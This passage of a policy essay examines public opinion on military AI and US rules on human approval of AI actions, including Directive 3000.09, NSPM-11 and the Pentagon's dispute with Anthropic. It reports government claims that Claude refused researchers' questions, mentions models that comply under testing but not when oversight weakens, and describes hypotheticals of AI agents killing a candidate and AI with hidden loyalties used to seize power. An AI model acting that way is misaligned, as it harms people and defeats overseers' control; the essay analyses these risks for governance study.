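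Concern about another attack hardly declined either, and 80 percent of the remaining panel members were still worried in 2004. Trust in government fell much more, from over 60 percent just after the attacks to about 30 percent by late 2004, according to an Independent Institute review of Davis's book. Between the 2003 and 2004 interviews, people who lost trust in the government tended to become more supportive of civil liberties, while changes in fear had no clear effect. Public support for a check may therefore recover while the danger still seems serious, if people come to doubt the officials who gained power when the check was removed.

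### When a rival builds the weapon

These surveys about terrorism don't test the argument that a country should drop legal checks because a rival has fewer, since terrorists had no comparable legal system. Polls on AI weapons come closer to testing it. In August 2018, Brookings asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and 30 percent agreed. The figure rose to 45 percent when the question added that adversaries were already developing them.

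Gallup found a similar pattern in a 2025 poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit. In the poll, 39 percent supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it, but 53 percent said they would support it if other countries developed such weapons first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that American defence officials frame competition with China in the same way.

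Mentioning a rival added about 15 points in both polls, taken seven years apart. But Brookings asked the same people both questions, and some may have changed their answer because the follow-up seemed to invite it.

An experiment avoids that problem by giving different people different versions of a question. *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes one that Horowitz ran with a convenience sample, which is made up of people who are easy to recruit and doesn't represent the whole population. Some read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, and others read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, or that they were not. A comparison group read none of these statements. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous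 Weapons Systems*, Horowitz told a student audience that support also rose when people learned that other countries were developing the weapons, and that moral qualms then "go away". The later polls don't justify a claim that strong, since almost half of Gallup's respondents still did not support the weapons in that case.

Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, objected that Horowitz gave people reasons to favour the weapons but none to oppose them, such as civilian deaths or malfunctions. She thought public opinion was better measured by his neutral question, on which 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Horowitz replied that he wanted to know how political arguments change opinion, and that people rarely form views on foreign policy without hearing any. His method suits the question of whether a government could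 persuade voters to give up a check. But in a real debate opponents would also make their case, and the 2001 detention questions suggest that this could matter a great deal.

The type of enemy may affect public support for autonomous weapons less than the weapons the enemy has built. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected support for using autonomous weapons in similar ways across the four countries. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. However, both opponents were dangerous, and the researchers did not vary whether the opponent had autonomous weapons.

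The questions in all these studies are about building or using a weapon, not about whether someone must approve each strike. A voter could want the United States to match China's autonomous weapons and still want an officer to authorize every attack.

### Human control and the race with China

Human control is popular when pollsters ask about it directly. In a December 2020 survey covering 28 countries, 62 percent opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 21 percent supported them (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong*, 2021). A campaign against such weapons commissioned the survey. Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports a poll by another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which found that 75 percent of Americans wanted meaningful human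 judgment in decisions about lethal force and 76 percent worried that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of citizens.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found a similar but less absolute preference in an academic survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. People rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Its average rating still fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89, so many people who prefer human control might accept weapons without it.

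In this survey, support for military AI was only weakly linked to attitudes toward particular rivals, and more strongly linked to willingness to use military force. Trust in China had no clear link with support in any of the nine countries. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but the difference between complete trust and complete distrust was only about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

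Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but these people were slightly more supportive of it than others. One possible reason is that they also think their country needs it. If so, warnings about a rival's AI could increase support both for a check and for removing it. The survey measured everything at once, so it can't establish whether fear of a rival caused the support.

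In American polls on regulation, the argument from a foreign rival looks less persuasive. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that most Americans think leading in AI is very important. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that when voters had to choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. The America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked about the pace of AI development before and after raising the threat of Chinese leadership. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percent (presumably percentage points), but only to 33 percent.

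These results don't fully apply to checks on the state, because people who hear "AI rules" may think of rules for companies. That could also explain why *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI. Someone who distrusts the government has good reason to want limits on its surveillance, but less reason to want it to regulate technology firms.

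### Officers, officials and secrecy

Voters seldom decide whether to remove a check, so the views of officers and officials may matter more. Carpenter reports that most military personnel in her 2013 survey opposed autonomous weapons, as most other Americans did. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, asked American service members about working with AI in a hypothetical war against a country with roughly comparable forces. They were generally sceptical, and their trust depended partly on regulatory oversight. Some of the people who would have to follow an authorization requirement may therefore see it as a reason to rely on the system.

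Competition can still change what people do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Observing choices has an advantage over asking for opinions, but the game was simplified and participants had no law or superior to answer to. The pattern came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

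Public opinion can influence officials only if the public knows what they are doing. About two-thirds of Davis and Silver's respondents opposed government monitoring of telephone calls and email, but the NSA had begun such monitoring under Stellar Wind before the first interviews. Carpenter cites research showing that most Americans opposed torture throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even in scenarios that favoured it, but the CIA tortured prisoners in secret. Polls are therefore a better guide to whether a government could openly suspend a check than to whether it would secretly bypass one.

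### An experiment on approval rules

No published experiment appears to test whether people would keep an authorization requirement on state AI after learning that a rival has none. Researchers could run one by describing a rule that bars an AI system from firing on people until an officer approves, then randomly assigning respondents to four groups.

| Group | Additional information |
|---|---|
| A | none |
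| B | a rival has equally capable AI |
| C | a rival has equally capable AI and lets it fire without approval |
| D | the same as C, plus a reply from a defender of the rule |

Existing polls mix the effect of the rival's missing check with fear of its technology, and comparing B with C would separate the two. Comparing C with D would measure how much a reply helps. Respondents should be able to choose between keeping the rule, adding an emergency window, suspending the rule until a fixed date and abolishing it, because a yes-or-no question would hide support for the milder options.

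Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a warrant requirement for AI searches of citizens' messages, where a rival's freedom from the rule matters much less than it does in combat. If the rival's lack of a check reduced support for both rules equally, people would probably be reacting to the rival without considering how much each rule would disadvantage their own country.

If half of group B wanted to keep the rule, researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point fall in group C. Detecting a 5-point fall would take about 1,600 per group, or 6,400 in all. Interviewing the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. However, reading one paragraph is very different from hearing a president repeat the argument for months during a real crisis. A separate sample of military officers and legislative staff would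 show whether the people closest to the decision respond as voters do.

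## Rules on military AI in the United States since 2023

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want human judgment in decisions about lethal force, but no federal statute requires a person to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon. The rules come mainly from Pentagon directives and presidential memoranda, which the executive can rewrite without Congress's approval. It has rewritten or replaced several since January 2023, sometimes citing foreign rivals.

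### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The latest public version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

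Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve every strike. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible word and said the right level could differ between weapons and missions. A commander might exercise judgment by releasing a weapon to find its own targets within a certain area for a certain time. Because the word is flexible, a later administration could lower the required level of judgment without changing the text.

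The directive requires two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again before it reaches the troops. Like Biber and Ruhl's general permit, this approval covers every later use within its scope. If the algorithms, missions or targets change substantially, the officials must review the weapon again. Developers may update AI software many times after approval, so it matters a lot who decides whether a change is substantial.

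The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, along with weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. It does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, because it now performs many of a weapon's functions. Otherwise, an officer could spend a few seconds approving each of hundreds of targets picked by a program, and the missile would still count as semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also argues for updating the definitions, but not replacing them.

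The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Legislative text summarized in AGORA, a database of AI rules, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it would last.

The 2023 version of the directive mentions adversaries only as something testers must prepare for, which makes rivals a reason for more testing. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the department attributed the update to new technology, its own reorganization and changes in the security environment, and the core of the policy stayed the same. Even so, some were already arguing that the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do, a view the Congressional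 Research Service (2026) attributes to some senior military and defence leaders. The directive does not forbid developing them, since it bans no autonomous weapon outright.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the directive hinders the military, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The reviewers may have stopped dangerous weapons, delayed useful ones or approved every weapon they reviewed.

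### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), on AI in national security. A companion framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. It also required agencies to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

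Some of these prohibitions added little to existing law. For example, one barred agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing free speech, which was already illegal. Others, including the nuclear rule, went further. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and follow minimum safeguards, which their chief AI officers could waive.

Biden's memorandum also warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if it adopted AI too slowly. Biden used the warning to argue for quicker adoption, but he imposed new checks at the same time. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued that high standards would speed the government up. Clear rules could have this effect because officials tend to hold back when they are unsure what is allowed. If Sullivan was right, the third premise of the argument from a rival fails for at least some checks, because they help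 the country compete.

Two months later Congress put a related principle into the annual defence act, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president could replace Biden's memorandum unilaterally but would need Congress to repeal this provision.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

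Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo in January 2026 saying the department would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Hegseth set up a board that could waive internal requirements not set by statute. He also told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days.

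Creating the waiver board delegated the power to waive rules to a body whose purpose was to remove obstacles. The contract clause prevented suppliers from adding their own prohibitions.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. Unlike the argument from a rival, his claim doesn't depend on what rules the rival follows. Two countries with identical approval procedures could still be in a race, and each could gain by dropping its own procedures.

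### The Anthropic dispute

The contract clause conflicted with an agreement the Pentagon already had. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon demanded access for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

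The surveillance limit is a flat prohibition, while the weapons limit is more like an authorization requirement, since a person must make the final decision to use force. But a private company had written both limits, and they bound the government only as long as it wanted that company's product.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would therefore have permitted some of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

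Pentagon officials said that they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. They objected to letting a supplier, rather than elected officials and the law, decide how the military uses its tools, and they said that a commander must be able to count on a tool during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said one potential operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused a request at a critical moment.

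In late February 2026 Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to compel it to supply Claude under a law meant for essential industries. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, in the first week of the war with Iran. The military was using Claude in that war.

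The threat from a foreign rival was also an argument against banning Claude, and one official called losing the model unilateral disarmament. The same threat could therefore support either dropping the supplier to escape the contract limits or accepting the limits to keep a model the government valued. The government could also have kept Claude for most work and bought another model for the uses that Anthropic excluded.

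Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The first statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled Hegseth's use of this statute unlawful and permanently blocked the designation based on it. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

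The second statute covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a system. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026; ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, and read unclear parts of the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It did not require bad intent, and found it enough that Anthropic's training of Claude could limit military operations. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute too required malicious intent.

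According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the order resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. The California judge had concluded otherwise from the same record. The appeals court also accepted that no less restrictive measure was available, and it excused as harmless the department's failure to follow the required procedure before the designation.

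The appeals court's reading fits Howell and Ahmed's finding that justices interpret statutes more in the government's favor during wartime, although one ruling is weak evidence and the California judge reached the opposite conclusion. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. As of 13 November, Anthropic had challenged the ruling and the designation remained in force, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

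### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. A new chapter on the future discusses fully autonomous weapons. It says American forces may have to "adopt completely autonomous systems" because war is getting faster and adversaries are making progress with their own AI.

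This passage cites what rivals can build, not whether they let their systems fire without approval, so it contains the first premise of the argument from a rival but not the second. The speed of war is a separate reason, much like Eisenhower's reason for authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

The chapter predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Under the latter, an action goes ahead unless a person stops it, so a distracted or overloaded officer in effect approves it. The more targets the software handles, the less closely the officer can examine each one.

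The doctrine describes a possible future and has not itself removed an approval rule. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it tells the military to avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". How much this assurance covers depends on which decisions officials consider critical.

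A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revision the result of a "multi-year process", although its timing might suggest a response to the war with Iran. The previous update was in September 2024, under Biden. The new edition also says more about preventing civilian harm. It came out weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed an estimated 120 children. In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, possibly leading to faulty AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

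### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This memorandum comes closer than the other documents to a full argument from a rival. In it, Trump wrote that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors had used AI and autonomous technology for military and intelligence purposes "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties".

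That second claim is a version of the premise that the rival lacks the check. Trump named no country and cited no evidence about how any rival's forces approve strikes. He also gave no example of a mission that failed because of Biden's rules, although the public version of a presidential order is unlikely to include one. The memorandum ordered a classified annex, which may contain more.

Trump openly set aside the old prohibitions when he replaced NSM-25. Of the six routes of erosion, this is closest to suspension, but it is better described as a repeal because he set no end date. He also didn't argue that the United States should have no restraint because its rival has none. He promised "rigorous oversight" and ordered agencies to adopt only AI that they could control.

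The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Because this covers only surveillance that is already forbidden, an agency that stretches the law can still claim to comply. Biden's rule specifically prohibited tracking people solely for exercising their rights, so an outsider could more easily recognize a violation. The public text of NSPM-11 has no counterpart to his nuclear rule either, although Congress's statement of policy remains in effect. Both presidents' memoranda left enforcement to the executive, and NSPM-11 expressly gives nobody a right to sue.

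Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy says no company may be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's approval. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former AI official at the NSA, connects these terms to the Anthropic dispute. He thinks the memorandum settles who controls a system once the military has it, but leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use.

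Supporters and critics disagree about whether the memorandum keeps enough restraints on the use of AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes it as a way to give American forces the best AI while ensuring its responsible use. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

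The update to Directive 3000.09 could matter more than either view of the memorandum. Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. He wanted the new version to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but did not say whether the senior approvals should stay. Lawyers writing for Mondaq thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* linked concern about the rewrite to the Pentagon's use of AI in Venezuela and Iran.

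By early December, three months after the deadline, no reliable report of a new directive had appeared. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a new version without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Under a law passed in December 2023, the secretary must tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, so they might know before the public does. Nobody outside the government can say whether the two rounds of approval and the phrase on human judgment will remain.

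### Approvals for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth changed how officials decide on requests for weapons that shoot down or jam drones. An official who rejects a request must now send a signed explanation to a Pentagon task force on drones, according to ExecutiveGov. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days, and officials are to grant interim approval when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable.

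In a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He wrote that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". He called small drones "the defining threat of our time" but named no rival state in the lines Vincent quotes.

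None of the six routes quite describes this change. The authorization requirement remains, and the same kind of official can still say no, but refusing now takes more effort and attracts more attention. Suppose that a system has a probability *p* of being unsafe. Let *H* be the harm from approving an unsafe system and *D* the harm from refusing a safe one. An official who weighs only these harms refuses when

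*p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*).

If refusing also has a personal cost *c*, the official refuses only when

*p* > (*D* + *c*) / (*H* + *D*).

With the invented values *H* = 9, *D* = 1 and *c* = 1, the threshold rises from 10 to 20 percent, so a system with a 15 percent chance of being unsafe would now pass, though it would have failed before.

Hegseth could reply that the old procedure was biased toward refusal. Officials can expect blame for an accident caused by a weapon they approved, but seldom for an attack that a weapon held up in review might have stopped. If so, they probably refused too often, and making refusal harder would partly correct the bias. A fairer design would require signed reasons for approving risky systems, not only for refusals.

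The memo covers only buying and fielding counter-drone weapons and does not change the rules on when troops may use them. Directive 3000.09 already exempted many of these weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people. The danger the memo addresses is also less speculative than the one in the targeting doctrine, since drones have repeatedly entered the airspace over American bases.

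### The GAO report

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI projects on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials on ten projects, out of more than 300, that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets or processing surveillance. It assessed the projects against a 2021 Pentagon memo with six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and continuous monitoring. These principles are guidance, so officials can depart from them without breaking a rule.

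KJZZ reports that most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said that their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in the field. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so these answers cannot show how common the problems are.

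The report's evidence on staffing covers the whole department. The division that promotes responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its own plan, according to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News report. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. This is the report's plainest example of neglect, because the principles remain official policy but few people have the job of applying them.

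Officials blamed the council's inactivity on other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI, and did not cite a foreign rival. The inactivity also began before Biden left office. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the council's staffing and give it a charter, but had done neither by 22 October.

### Crisis measures and ordinary changes of policy

The steps differ in what they changed and in how they used foreign rivals.

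| Date | Step | Effect on checks | Route of erosion | Use of a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Directive 3000.09 | kept two rounds of approval for weapons | none | a condition for testing |
| October 2024 | NSM-25 | added prohibited uses | none | a reason to adopt AI faster |
| January 2026 | AI strategy memo | let a board waive internal rules | delegation | military AI as a race |
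| March 2026 | Anthropic designation | penalized a supplier for its limits | closest to suspension | an argument against the ban |
| April 2026 | Targeting doctrine | foresaw AI starting actions | none yet | its advances in AI |
| June 2026 | NSPM-11 | repealed NSM-25 | closest to suspension | its lack of oversight |
| September 2026 | Counter-drone memo | made refusals harder | none of the six | drones, no named state |
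| October 2026 | GAO report | exposed unfilled oversight posts | neglect | none |

None of these changes relied on an emergency power. The January memo came before the war with Iran, the targeting doctrine had been in preparation for years, and Trump signed NSPM-11 after the April ceasefire. The Anthropic designation came in the first week of the war, but the contract dispute began before it. The change of president explains more than the timing of the war does. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, with no military crisis to prompt it.

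The counter-drone memo comes closest to a crisis measure, since it responded to a surge of drones over bases, but Hegseth didn't present its faster approvals as temporary. The government didn't claim for any of the changes that a check must go "for now", so it made no promise to restore one that anyone could later hold it to. The recent record is therefore closer to Lasswell's lasting rivalry than to Higgs's cycle of crisis and retrenchment, and it doesn't show how these rules would fare in a sudden emergency.

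Some rules became stricter in the same period. In September, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued guidance requiring human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An administration that wants to adopt AI quickly may still keep approval rules that protect its own systems from failure.

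### The statement with China and the defence bill

In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi issued a statement on human control in November 2026. These statements weaken the claim that China's declared policy recognizes no limits. They are much weaker evidence of what Chinese forces actually do, because neither government can inspect the other's software or orders. They also do not bind American officers unless a law or directive puts them into effect.

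Congress could provide that law. In the summer of 2026, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the yearly defence bill (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision meant to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). Humans could keep that authority without approving each strike, so the provision's effect would depend on the final definitions. Nguyen wants Congress to go further and write the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful surveillance into statute.

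The same Senate bill would help the military build more autonomous weapons. One section would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On 30 September, Hegseth had announced plans for a similar Autonomous Warfare Command. The president can create a command under existing law, but some of the buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

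The officials planning the command have prepared for Congress to do nothing. In a memo of 30 November, they wrote that without new legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They are not claiming a power to ignore Congress, because the secretary can delegate only powers he already holds. But the command could start work by its target date of 1 October 2027 even if Congress has not passed a rule on human authority over its weapons. Negotiators were still working on the final defence bill in early December.

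## Whether approval rules for government AI could hold in a crisis

If Congress requires a person to approve certain actions by government AI, whether the rule holds in a crisis will depend partly on where its drafters put it. They could write it into a statute or a supplier's contract, train a model to follow it, or build it into hardware that works only with keys from several people. The times in the table are rough estimates.

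| Place | Who can remove the rule | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | the legislature, or an executive that ignores or rereads the law | days to months, or at once in secret | everyone if the legislature acts, perhaps nobody if the executive does |
| Supplier's contract | the government by changing suppliers, or the supplier by giving way | days to months | the two parties |
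| Trained behaviour | whoever can retrain or replace the model | hours to weeks | its engineers, and outsiders with a right to test it |
| Hardware or split keys | the key holders together, or whoever may replace the equipment | at once if the holders agree, otherwise weeks to years | the key holders and any inspectors |

Repealing a statute takes a public vote, which gives opponents a chance to object, but frightened legislatures can vote quickly. Hungary's government submitted its coronavirus bill on 20 March 2020, and parliament passed it ten days later. George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the September 2001 attacks. Without a crisis, changes take longer. The European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and the European Union enacted them the following July in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

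A limit in a contract lasts only as long as the government wants that supplier, as the Anthropic dispute showed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 calls for agencies to bring in several competing suppliers quickly, so that they don't depend on any single one. That makes it easier to drop a company that sets limits. But a company can sue and talk to reporters, so the public is more likely to hear when a limit is removed.

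A model trained to refuse unapproved actions would also refuse them in secret programmes that no judge or legislator knows about. However, if someone retrained the model, an ordinary user might not notice until it did something it used to refuse. Outside testers could catch the change if they are allowed to test the version in use, not just the one the government first bought.

Split keys divide the power to approve among several people. Suppose a system acts only when three of five key holders agree. If each has a 90 percent chance of being reachable in time and approves every proper order, a proper order is approved 99 percent of the time. If each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing to an improper order, it is approved 6 percent of the time. With a single key holder, the figures would be 90 and 20 percent. The chances given for each key holder are invented, and the calculation assumes that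 the five decide independently. If one minister appoints them all and can dismiss them, they will tend to decide the same way, and splitting the keys will add little protection. The equipment also needs outside inspection because, as the dispute over the Minuteman codes suggests, a lock can stay in place for years without stopping anyone.

### Law-following AI

An approval rule inside a model requires the model to refuse orders from its own users. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that the law should require this of AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It argues that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. It contrasts such an agent with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that serves the person it works for. A henchman may still obey most laws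 most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't stop him.

*Law-Following AI* is most concerned about government because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so the threat of damages does little to deter them. It therefore proposes requiring authorization for the agents themselves. Anyone deploying one in a high-stakes role would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, stress that an agent must do so even when instructed to break the law. As a second barrier, technical measures could keep AI henchmen, which would obey such instructions, from running on large computing systems.

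O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI agents to read laws in ordinary language, keep up with changes and consult human lawyers in hard cases, whereas older proposals had programmers translate a few laws into code. They put constitutional law and the core of criminal law first, and would let an agent take some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience to every law.

In one hypothetical case set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a military team of AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. They also imitate the coding style of foreign hackers, which might lead investigators to blame a rival country for the government's own crime. The government could then cite the attack as a reason to remove more checks on its power.

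Critics doubt that training can make AI's obedience to the law last. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents, but warns that a model might comply under testing and stop when oversight weakens. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem that even a perfectly obedient AI could do harm, because acts that are harmless when a person does them can be harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. For example, a police officer may lawfully notice who walks into a clinic, and a law-following system might conclude that it may record everyone who enters any clinic for years. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the research agenda for law-following AI, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarizes their discussions without claiming that they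 agreed.

### Fewer people who can refuse

Officials who can refuse an order have long helped uphold legal checks, such as those who threatened to resign over Stellar Wind in 2004. The commander of South Korea's special forces later testified that President Yoon had told him in December 2024 to drag lawmakers out of the parliament building. He refused, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law that night.

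Leaders may need such people less as AI takes over more government work. In a 2025 report subtitled *How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that everyone else trusts. Or a few people could have sole access to the most capable AI. Davidson discusses the report in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

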